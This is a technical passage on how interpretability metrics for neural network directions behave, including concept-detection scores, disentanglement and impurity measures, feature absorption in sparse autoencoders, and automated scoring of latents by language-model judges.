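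S1 and S2 can distinguish bases that have the same simple count. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) reports detector counts for ResNet18 in each of Broden's categories. These add up to 201 different concepts for both the natural basis and the basis from the 2023 unsupervised method. But S2 is 18.26 for the natural basis and 28.39 for the learned one, because the learned detectors overlap more with the annotated regions. The learned thresholds may account for some of that difference.

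However, without a cut-off, very weak matches also count. A set of 512 directions with an IoU of 0.01 each would have no detectors by Bau and colleagues' standard but an S1 of 5.12.

### Copies, extra directions and easy concepts

The next table shows how the scores respond when the four-concept example changes. The last column divides S1 by the number of directions, which gives the mean IoU. (The lamp detector doesn't enter the count in the second column, because its IoU equals 0.04 and the rule requires more.)

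| Basis | Concepts above 0.04 | S1 | S2 | S1 / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Unsupervised | 2 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 0.295 |
| Supervised, every direction copied | 3 | 1.68 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Supervised, sky detector copied | 3 | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Supervised, four useless directions added | 3 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.105 |
| Supervised, only the sky detector kept | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

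Copying every direction doubles S1 without adding any information. S2, the count and the mean stay the same, but copying only the best detector raises the mean.

The directions in Doumanoglou and colleagues' unsupervised bases are perpendicular, so none can be an exact copy of another. Two directions may still have the same label, and the scores don't show whether the second one is useful. Suppose one detector marks exactly the sky in every image, with an IoU of 1. If two detectors replace it, each marking a different half of the sky, S1 is still 1 but S2 falls to 0.5, although the pair still finds all of the sky. If both detectors mark the same half, S1 and S2 are again 1 and 0.5, but the pair misses the other half.

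Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that their unsupervised bases have an advantage because they can use several directions for one concept, and that their sparsity objective makes these directions cover different parts of the data. Even a high S1 cannot confirm this, and neither can S2. A more direct test would merge the regions of all detectors with the same label and compute the IoU of the merged region.

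Adding directions cannot lower S1 or S2 if the existing labels and thresholds stay the same, because an IoU is never negative. A useless direction leaves both scores unchanged, and one that is even slightly better raises S1. S2 rises only if a new direction has a new label or beats the existing detector for a label already in use.

Bau and colleagues tried something similar with a real network, AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, widened its last convolutional layer from 256 channels to 768, and retrained it. The number of detectors and the number of different concepts both rose. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of different concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached a limit in separating concepts, or that no more concepts were useful for recognising scenes. Because they trained a new network for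 each width, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of adding directions to a fixed feature space.

Both S1 and S2 also give more weight to concepts with high IoUs. In the example, raising the IoU for sky from 0.40 to 0.44 adds as much as the lamp detector does. A basis with only two detectors, sky at 0.44 and tree at 0.40, would match the supervised basis on both scores without detecting cars or lamps. IoU tends to be higher for common concepts, so the sums give them more weight. The count weights all concepts that pass the cut-off equally, and mAP does the same for all concepts on its list.

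A total can also hide a change in the kinds of concept detected. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, the network had more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, so they break down their counts by category. S1 and S2 are sums, so they can be broken down in the same way.

### Dividing by the size of the basis

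Unlike the AUiC, which is an average over channels, S1 is a total, because Doumanoglou and colleagues wanted to compare the absolute scores of bases of different sizes. In their experiments, the supervised basis had 660 directions and the others had 512. Since each direction has one label and an IoU of at most 1, S2 could in principle reach 660 for the supervised basis but only 512 for the others. Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised basis's larger size may be one reason for its higher S2.

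Dividing by the size of the basis removes this advantage but favors small bases. In the table, discarding three of the four supervised detectors nearly doubles the mean, from 0.21 to 0.40. One could therefore get a high mean by keeping only the best direction.

Results from Losch and colleagues show how much dividing by the number of channels can matter. They inserted narrow layers into networks that segment street scenes, replacing 1,024 channels at one point with at most 50. On 19 classes, the AUiC rose from about 0.05 to almost 0.6. Multiplying each average by the number of channels gives about 51 for the original layer and at most 30 for the narrow one, so an undivided score would have reversed the ranking. The average suits their purpose, since they wanted a few channels that people could inspect one by one, but it would be a poor guide to how many concepts someone could find in the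 layer.

S2 could instead be divided by the number of concepts in the dataset. The result would be a mean over concepts, where each concept contributes the best IoU among the directions labelled with it, or zero if there are none. This would be easier to interpret than a total such as 28.39, and discarding directions could not raise it. For a supervised basis with a detector for every concept, it would be the IoU equivalent of mAP. But it would rank bases on the same dataset in the same order as S2, so larger bases would keep their advantage.

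### The basis impurity score

S1 and S2 use only each direction's IoU for its own label, so a direction that detects dogs with an IoU of 0.20 scores the same whether its IoU for cats is 0 or 0.15. In their 2024 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues added a third score, S3, as a faster alternative to the oracle impurity score, an existing measure of how well a model separates concepts. A lower S3 is better.

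It uses two matrices with a row for each direction and a column for each concept. Matrix A contains the validated IoU of every direction for every concept. Matrix P is the ideal, with a 1 at each direction's assigned label and 0 everywhere else. The score is

S3 = ‖P − A‖_F / √(I·|C|),

where |C| is the number of concepts and ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As the matrices have I·|C| entries, S3 is the root-mean-square difference between the actual and the ideal entries. Each direction adds

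(1 − φᵢ)² + the sum of its squared IoUs for all other concepts

to the total before the division and the square root. The first part is the penalty for detecting its own concept imperfectly, and the second is the penalty for overlapping with other concepts.

If a basis detects nothing, every entry of A is 0, and each direction adds exactly 1. The total is I, so

S3 = √(I / (I·|C|)) = 1/√|C|.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a basis that detects nothing scores 0.0289. The scale therefore runs in practice from 0 to about 0.03, although the definition seems to allow values up to 1. Lower scores are better, and the published values for the bases of ResNet18 and VGG16 lie between 0.0256 and 0.0272, only 6 to 11 per cent below the score for detecting nothing.

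Even this small margin depends on how many concepts the calculation used, which the paper doesn't state. Broden's six categories contain 1,376 concepts in total if a word is counted once for each category it appears in. With that count, a basis that detected nothing would score 0.0270, and the two natural bases, at 0.0272 and 0.0271, would be slightly worse. The published values of S1 and S3 for VGG16 can be consistent with each other only if the calculation used at least about 1,180 concepts, so it could have used either 1,197 or 1,376.

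Despite its name, S3 mostly measures how weakly the directions detect their own concepts. If every direction had the same IoU φ for its own label and no overlap with other concepts, S3 would be (1 − φ)/√|C|. For the natural basis of ResNet18, the mean IoU is 35.52/512, or 0.069. Assuming 1,197 concepts, the formula gives 0.0269, and the published S3 is 0.0272. Overlap with other concepts can therefore account for only about 2 per cent of the squared score. In the other bases of the two networks, it can account for at most about 5 per cent.

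This is partly because squaring makes small overlaps close to zero. For the direction with IoUs of 0.20 for dogs and 0.15 for cats, the overlap with cats adds only 0.0225 to a penalty of 0.64. Raising the IoU for dogs to just over 0.214 would offset that, although the direction would still respond to both animals.

S3 doesn't penalise repeated labels or missing concepts either. In the four-concept example, if no detector overlaps with another concept, S3 is 0.40 for the supervised basis and 0.35 for the unsupervised one, compared with 0.50 for detecting nothing. The unsupervised basis scores better even though it has no detector for cars or lamps. Copying every supervised direction leaves S3 at 0.40, adding four useless directions worsens it to 0.45, and keeping only the sky detector improves it to 0.30. In all these cases, S3 improves, worsens or stays the same when the mean IoU does.

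A score of zero is also impossible when the annotated concepts overlap. A perfect car detector marks the cars' wheels too, so it has a positive IoU for "wheel" and incurs a penalty.

Small differences in S3 therefore need care. For VGG16, the 2023 method's basis scores 0.0265 and the 2024 method's scores 0.0264, which differ only in the last published digit. Values from different datasets are not comparable, because adding concepts that no direction detects lowers S3 without changing the basis. The ResNet50 bases score about 0.023, but on a different set of labels that also includes actions. Dividing S3 by 1/√|C| would make scores easier to interpret, because a basis that detected nothing would then score 1 on any dataset. With 1,197 concepts, the natural basis of ResNet18 would score 0.94.

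## Measuring how well directions separate concepts

S3 is a poor measure of how well a basis separates concepts. More sensitive measures come from research on *disentangled representations*. Researchers there usually use synthetic images, for which they know the value of every concept used to generate each image, such as the object's colour or the camera's height. A model encodes each image as a short list of numbers, and the measures describe how the concepts are distributed over those numbers. Each number corresponds to the projection onto one direction, so the same measures work for any feature basis with labelled data.

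### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, train a separate predictor for each concept and let it use all the directions. They build a matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of direction i for predicting concept j. Importance is the absolute value of the weight in a linear predictor, while in a random forest, which averages many decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split on that direction.

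*Disentanglement* looks along a row of this matrix. Dividing the row by its sum gives the shares Pᵢⱼ, and the score for direction i is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

and K is the number of concepts. H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread. With logarithms to base K, it is 0 if the direction matters for only one concept and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score weights each direction by its share of the total importance, so unused directions hardly count.

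*Completeness* looks down a column. Dividing the column by its sum gives the shares P̃ᵢⱼ, and the score for concept j is

Cⱼ = 1 − H(P̃ⱼ), where H(P̃ⱼ) = −Σᵢ P̃ᵢⱼ log_L P̃ᵢⱼ

and L is the number of directions. The overall score is the mean over concepts. *Informativeness* is simply the error of the predictors. It is needed because importances are relative, and even a concept that the predictors can barely recover has a column of them.

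The table gives the importances of three directions for three concepts, with the resulting scores.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Direction 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Direction 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| **Completeness** | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.00 | |

For direction 1, the entropy is −(0.9 log₃ 0.9 + 0.1 log₃ 0.1) = 0.30, so its disentanglement is 0.70. The three rows have the same sum, so the overall disentanglement is the unweighted mean, 0.65. Dividing the dogs column by its sum, 1.7, gives shares of 0.53, 0.47 and 0. Their entropy is 0.63, so the completeness for dogs is 0.37. The overall completeness is 0.47.

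Directions 1 and 2 both concentrate on dogs. If they encoded nothing else, each would have a disentanglement of 1, but the completeness for dogs would still be 0.37 because two directions share the concept. Cats have the lowest completeness because no direction is mainly about them, which the disentanglement scores don't show.

Completeness depends on the size of the basis because the number of directions, L, is the base of the logarithm. When two directions share a concept equally, the penalty is log_L 2. This is 0.63 for a basis of three directions but only 0.07 for a dictionary of 16,384, which leaves the concept's completeness at 0.93. Comparing completeness scores therefore favors large dictionaries over small supervised bases.

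Disentanglement also depends on how the importances are scaled. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), an extension of the framework, requires the importances for each concept to add up to 1. Rescaling the table's columns this way leaves completeness at 0.47 but lowers disentanglement from 0.65 to 0.46, because cats then count as much as dogs. Random forest importances already add up to 1, while the weights of linear predictors generally don't.

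The choice of predictor can change the scores even more. Eastwood and Williams tested several models on computer-generated pictures of a teapot, with two viewing angles and three colour components as the concepts. PCA had a disentanglement of 0.29 with linear predictors and 0.50 with random forests. Eastwood and colleagues later scored the raw pixels of photographs of a robot arm, which had a disentanglement of 0.22 with neural-network predictors and 0.84 with random forests. The random-forest score would mean that single pixels separated the concepts far better than a model trained to disentangle them, which scored 0.39. A likely reason for the high score is that trees can pick out a few pixels that depend on only one concept, such as the colour of the background.

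The same experiment included the 512 activations of a ResNet18 image classifier. Neural-network predictors recovered the concepts from these activations almost perfectly, but disentanglement was 0.16 and completeness was 0.10. This natural basis contained nearly all the information about the concepts, although the information was spread over many neurons.

### The gap between the two best directions

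Two other measures, which don't require a matrix of importances, evaluate each direction separately and compare the best direction for a concept with the second best.

The *mutual information gap* (MIG) comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*. The mutual information I(z; c) between a projection z and a concept c is the amount by which knowing z reduces the uncertainty about c. It can't exceed the entropy H(c), the uncertainty about the concept to begin with. The score is

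MIG = the mean over concepts of [I(z₁; c) − I(z₂; c)] / H(c),

where z₁ and z₂ are the projections with the most and second most information about c.

*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) uses prediction instead. Its *separated attribute predictability* (SAP) score is computed from a table of how well each direction alone predicts each concept. For a continuous concept, the entry is the share of the concept's variance explained by a linear fit to the projections onto the direction. For a categorical concept, it is the balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of the best thresholds on those projections. Directions whose projections hardly vary get an entry of 0. SAP is the difference between the top two entries for a concept, averaged over concepts.

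Suppose two unrelated concepts, A and B, are each present (1) in half of the images and absent (0) in the other half. The next table compares four ways of encoding them.

| What the directions contain | Disentanglement | Completeness | MIG | SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A; A; B | 1 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A + B; B − A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2A + B; nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

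In the second row, two directions carry A. Disentanglement is unaffected, but the gap for A disappears, which halves both MIG and SAP. The duplicate would also halve them in a dictionary of 16,384 directions, but it would barely lower completeness there.

In the last row, a single direction takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a predictor can work out both concepts from them. No other direction contains information about either concept, so both gaps are as large as possible, even though the direction mixes the two concepts completely. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a high SAP score doesn't rule out such mixing. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) therefore treats MIG and SAP as measures of completeness.

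SAP's scale is also awkward for categories. The ideal basis in the first row scores only 0.5, because the wrong direction still has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance level. The last row scores 1 only because its second direction never varies.

Measures that sound alike can rank models in opposite orders. An earlier score by Higgins and colleagues takes pairs of images that share the value of one concept, averages the absolute differences between their encodings, and trains a linear classifier to predict which concept they share. The classifier may combine several directions, so the score doesn't require each concept to have its own direction. Kumar and colleagues compared two models on pictures of simple shapes. Their own model had the higher Higgins score (98.7 against 95.7) but a much lower SAP score (0.19 against 0.55). In the images generated by varying one number in the encoding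 at a time, the other model separated the concepts better, which agreed with the SAP scores.

### Rotation and the impossibility result

The third row of the table shows the ideal basis rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Each direction now has half the information about each concept, and all four scores fall to 0. Rotation also generally changes the detection scores for single directions, and therefore S1, S2 and S3.

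The rotation needn't change informativeness, because a linear predictor can undo it by adjusting its weights. Decision trees can't do this as easily, because each split uses only one direction. Eastwood and colleagues tested a nearly even mixture of the true concept values. Disentanglement was low with every predictor, at no more than 0.21, but linear predictors recovered the concepts perfectly. On the robot-arm images, the mixture's *explicitness*, which measures how simple a predictor can be and still do well, was 1.0 with neural networks and 0.72 with random forests.

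A more disentangled encoding is therefore not necessarily more useful. Across 30 encodings of the robot-arm images, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on other tasks, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. Someone who wants to interpret individual directions has good reason to prefer an aligned basis, but it may not improve a linear probe.

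Rotation also limits what anyone can learn without labels. If two independent concepts each follow a standard normal distribution, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and standard normal, though each is an equal mixture of both concepts. A generator that rotates the new variables back before drawing an image produces the same images equally often, so even unlimited unlabelled data could not show which pair was the original.

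Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem arises for any two or more independent concepts with continuous distributions, however the concepts produce the data. The argument for normal distributions extends to others by converting each concept to a normal variable, rotating, and converting back. This gives infinitely many mixtures of the concepts, all consistent with the same data. An unsupervised method can still succeed, but only if its built-in assumptions (its *inductive bias*) happen to suit the data.

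Google Research's *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) describes the experiments that accompanied the proof, in which Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods on seven datasets and scored them with six metrics. The random seed and the training settings affected the scores more than the choice of method did. Five of the metrics correlated well with each other on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, but only mildly on more realistic images. The sixth sometimes correlated negatively with the rest. Agreement on simple images is therefore weak evidence that two metrics are interchangeable.

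Part of the disagreement between papers may come from how they compute the scores. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues computed Eastwood and Williams's scores using importances from gradient-boosted trees, which the original framework did not use. MIG can also be computed in more than one way for models that add noise to their encodings. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG with and without the noise, and the score is lower with it.

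Later work has looked for the assumptions that make unsupervised methods succeed. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) studies variational autoencoders, the standard models in this field, which compress images into a few noisy numbers. It attributes their success to a property of the usual datasets, in which the variance produced by the concepts lines up with the directions that the training objective favors. If so, good scores on those datasets don't show that the methods would work on others. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* instead adds information about how actions change a model's input.

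The impossibility result allows any generator, but other researchers restrict how the concepts produce the data. If the data are a linear mixture of independent concepts and at most one concept is Gaussian, ICA can recover the concepts up to order and scale. Eastwood and colleagues show that if there are as many directions as concepts, the predictors are linear, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all perfect, then each direction equals one concept, apart from order and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are perfect, the directions may still be any invertible linear mixture of the concepts.

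SAEs rely on an assumption of sparsity to select one of the possible dictionaries. Labels can help test whether this selects the concepts people care about. Rocchi and colleagues use supervised directions as a partial reference, and check whether they can recover each one by combining a few of an SAE's directions with non-negative weights. They don't expect every SAE direction to match a supervised one, because an SAE may find many concepts that nobody labelled.

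### Correlated concepts and impurity

The measures described so far work best when concepts are independent, as in many synthetic datasets, but real concepts often occur together. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) points out that the labels in CUB, a widely used dataset of bird photographs, are highly correlated. A direction that perfectly detects one of the labelled concepts must therefore also carry information about the others.

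Suppose half of the birds have black wings, half have black tails, and the two labels agree for 80 per cent of birds. Someone who knows only whether a bird's wings are black can then predict whether its tail is black with an AUC of 0.8. A direction with no leakage about the tail would have an AUC of 0.5 for it, but could not also detect black wings perfectly.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore compare the directions with the labels instead of with a target of zero. They train a small nonlinear model to predict each concept j from each direction i, and enter its AUC in a *purity matrix*. A second matrix contains the AUCs for predicting each concept from the true label of each other concept. For k concepts, the *oracle impurity score* is

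OIS = 2‖π(directions) − π(labels)‖_F / k,

where π stands for the purity matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. S3 has the same general form but makes no allowance for correlated concepts.

The table shows the score for three pairs of directions in the example of the birds.

| AUC for own concept | AUC for the other concept | OIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
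| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

The second pair carries more information about the other concept than the labels do, so it has real leakage. The third pair has no leakage but gets the worst score of the three.

Supervised directions can have excess leakage too. If black tails are easier to see than black wings, a classifier fitted to the wing labels may rely partly on the tail. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained two *concept bottleneck models* on data whose true concepts are independent. Such models predict labelled concepts first and then base their final answer on those predictions. The two models had almost identical accuracies, but the correlations among concept outputs differed markedly between them. The researchers conclude that supervision alone may not be enough for pure representations.

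A drawback of the OIS is that it needs one direction per concept, so the directions in an unsupervised basis must first be labelled and matched to the concepts. It also requires k² small models for k concepts, or 435,600 for a supervised basis of 660 concepts.

Information about a concept can also be scattered over several directions that each reveal little alone. The *niche impurity score* (NIS) is meant to detect this. For each concept, it excludes the directions whose absolute correlation with the concept is above a cut-off β (the concept's "niche") and measures the AUC of a classifier that predicts the concept from the remaining directions. The score is the average of this AUC over all concepts and over cut-offs from 0 to 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues interpret 0.5 as no impurity and 1 as complete dispersal.

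Unlike the OIS, this score has no reference based on the labels. In the bird example, the labels for wings and tails have a correlation of 0.6. For cut-offs below 0.6, both directions are in the niche and the classifier has no inputs, so the AUC is 0.5. Above 0.6, the classifier can use the other concept's direction and reach an AUC of 0.8. Even perfect labels would have an NIS of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62, so 0.5 is the wrong target in this example.

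Other researchers have found problems with both impurity scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that the NIS appeared to move in the opposite direction to a separate measure of leakage on the pairs of models compared. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that both scores indicated no impurity in models that predicted a concept partly from the wrong region of the image, because the scores only compare predictions with labels. Detecting this problem requires changing the image. Both scores remain in use, for example in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), but the OIS is easier to interpret when concepts are correlated.

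### Splitting and absorption in large dictionaries

Another difficulty is that a large SAE dictionary can divide a concept among several latents, each of which looks interpretable when inspected alone. In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has two or more in a larger one. For example, "mathematics" may split into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L".

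Sparse probes can measure splitting. If a probe's F1 score rises significantly when it can use one more latent, that latent probably carries part of the concept. Splitting lowers completeness but does little harm to interpretability if people can recognise the parts. Whether it is better to have one latent for "L" or two depends on what someone wants to study.

*Feature absorption* is more troublesome. It affects hierarchical concepts, where one is present only if a more general one is too. For instance, the word "short" always starts with "s". When absorption occurs, the latent for the general concept stops firing on some examples of that concept, and the latent for the specific concept also represents the general one.

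Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four synthetic features at right angles to one another. The first was active in 25 per cent of examples and each of the others in 5 per cent. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second feature could be active only if the first was, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of both features.

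The sparsity penalty explains the change. If every decoder direction has length one, reconstructing both features separately takes two activations of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A latent that points along their sum reconstructs the input equally well with a single activation of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. The change lowers the SAE's training loss but makes the first latent a worse detector.

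A latent can easily get a high detection score even when it misses many examples of its feature. In the toy model, the first latent misses a fifth of its feature's examples but has no false positives, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 score is 0.89.

The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One latent detected tokens that start with "s" with an F1 of 0.81, but on "short" it didn't fire, and a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for "starts with S" as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues set the "short" latent to zero while the model was naming the word's first letter, the model's preference for the correct letter changed far more than when they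 set any other latent to zero. If they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect.

To measure absorption more widely, they take the latents that sparse probing identifies for a letter and look for tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. They then remove other latents one at a time to find one that supplies the missing information. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correct detections for which they find such a latent. Every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, showed absorption, and changing the size or sparsity did not solve the problem.

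Measuring the rate requires a reliable probe and a concept whose correct labels are known. First letters are convenient because a given word always has the same first letter, but this also makes them an extreme case of a hierarchy. The rates for letters may therefore be a poor guide to how often an SAE misses examples of a looser concept, such as bias.

One response to both problems is to match a concept with a group of latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) build this group one latent at a time in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They start with the latent that best matches the concept's labels, remove the examples it covers, and add the latent that best matches the remaining examples. They repeat this until another latent no longer improves the F1 score or the group reaches a set size. The group fires whenever any of its latents fires.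 In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the first two latents together cover every example of the first feature, which raises the F1 score from 0.89 to 1.

Klotz and colleagues matched concepts better with up to three latents than with one, for all four types of SAE they tested, on both CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Three latents may be too few when many specific latents have absorbed the same general concept. The rule also can't express every combination. For example, Klotz and colleagues mention that an SAE might represent "striped belly" with one latent for stripes and one for bellies. A group that fires when either latent does would also fire on striped wings and plain bellies.

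*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle et al., 2025) proposes the *feature monosemanticity score* (FMS), which instead rewards concepts that depend on one latent. Computing it involves training a predictor to recover an annotated concept from the latents. The score is high if the best latent predicts the concept well by itself, accuracy falls sharply without that latent, and adding more latents helps little. Splitting lowers the score for much the same reason that a duplicate direction lowers MIG.

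Klotz and colleagues found that the average FMS hardly distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one on CUB, although it did so on COCO. They averaged the score over a whole dictionary, a use its designers had not intended. Still, a high average FMS is not enough to show that training has produced meaningful latents.

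## Scoring directions without annotated concepts

The scores in the previous sections depend on examples that people have labelled for concepts. Nobody has such labels for most of what a network might represent, and a dictionary can have millions of latents. One alternative is to have a language model describe what activates a direction, then test whether the description predicts activations on new examples. Another is to skip the description and test whether the examples that activate the direction have something in common.

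### Writing a description and testing it

Bills and colleagues developed an early version of the first approach in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), using GPT-4 to describe individual GPT-2 neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024).

The first step was to run a language model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fired. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents, about 15 per cent never fired on this text, so those latents had no activations to describe.

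For each of the other latents, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated it to a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The activating tokens were marked, with their activation strengths listed underneath, and the model wrote a short description. For a latent that fired on phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "circle back", the model described the pattern as words for movement or change that often indicate a return.

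Finally, they gave the description to a judge, also a language model, which had to predict where the latent would fire in other passages.

The oldest version of this last step is *simulation*, which Bills and colleagues introduced. The judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Suppose the latent for returning has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the words "We went back home". If the judge predicts 0, 4, 8 and 0, the correlation is 0.87.

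Paulo and colleagues replaced these numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the judge predicts whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In *fuzzing*, it is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent activates on those tokens. In the example, it should accept a mark on "back" and reject one on "home". They argue that because SAE latents are almost always at zero, predicting whether a latent fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They also estimate that, with Llama 70B as the judge, scoring 100,000 latents costs about $590 with detection and $680 with fuzzing, compared with at least $3,600 with simulation.

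Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent fires on "the" only in legal documents, but its description is just "the word *the*". The description scores well on fuzzing, because the marked tokens are the right ones, but badly on detection, because nearly every passage contains the word.

### Picking the odd one out

A low score can mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the description is poor. To separate the two, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scores latents without a description. A judge sees five passages and has to find the one that doesn't activate the latent. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, and the intruder has random tokens marked so that it doesn't stand out. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20 per cent.

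The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of the range. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent on a third of the latents and below 30 per cent on one in seven.

A high accuracy doesn't prove that a latent has only one meaning. For example, a latent might fire equally often on cooking and on tax law, and the judge might pick whichever passage shares its topic with no other. If the four activating passages are all on one topic, or split two and two, only the intruder fits that description. If they split three and one, which happens half of the time, the judge has to guess between the intruder and the single activating passage on the other topic. The expected accuracy is therefore 75 per cent, well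 above the average for real latents.

### Measuring the similarity of images

For vision models, Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, automated a related idea. Their *MonoSemanticity score* (MS) is high when the images that activate a direction resemble one another. It first rescales the direction's activations over a large set of images, so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is then

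MS = Σ rₙₘsₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, where rₙₘ = aₙaₘ,

and both sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m according to a separate image model, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

Suppose the set contains two parrots, a phone and a beach. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1. If the direction's activations are 1 and 0.8 on the parrots, 0.2 on the phone and 0 on the beach, then

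MS = (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.65.

If the second parrot and the phone swap activations, the score falls to 0.24.

The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give 0.13 for the first case. With that formula, a direction that responds to few images could never score close to 1. The published scores reach 1.00, so Pach and colleagues probably computed the weighted average used here.

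A study on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, checked the score (MS) against people's judgements with 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three of the 71 participants answered each question, and the majority chose the neuron with the higher MS in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement rose from 56 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Participants saw only the most strongly activating images, whereas the score uses all the images.

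This matters when comparing SAE latents with neurons. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the best neuron in each layer Pach and colleagues tested had an MS of 0.01, while the best latent in every SAE scored at least 0.57. Some of this gap may come from the rescaling. For example, in a set of 1,000 images, ten might have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while all other pairs have a similarity of 0. A latent with an activation of 1 on those ten and 0 elsewhere would have an MS of 0.9. A neuron with a rescaled activation of 1 on the same ten and about 0.5 on the rest would have an MS of almost 0, because pairs among the ten make up a tiny share of the total weight. Participants who saw only the ten strongest images would not be able to tell the latent from the neuron. The score therefore depends heavily on how sparse the activations are, as well as on what the strongest images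 have in common. Klotz and colleagues found that the average MS over a dictionary barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

### How well automated scores match human judgements

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well descriptions fitted passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to describing the activating tokens. The ratings covered 81 descriptions and 700 passages. The table compares the automated scores with these ratings and with the human judges' accuracy in the odd-one-out test.

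| Automated score | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with human odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, language model as judge | – | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | – |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |

(The first column uses rank correlations and the second ordinary ones.)

The figure of 0.84 has an advantage over the others, because the people and the language model were doing the same task. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 56 latents. The 95 per cent interval for detection's correlation of 0.50 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.67, so it overlaps with the interval for fuzzing.

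Human judges also disagree with each other somewhat. Across 40 latents, the accuracies of Paulo and Belrose's two judges had a correlation of 0.87. The accuracies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model they used, had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five sets of passages per latent, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. People generally did better than the model, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model wasn't finding patterns too convoluted for people to see.

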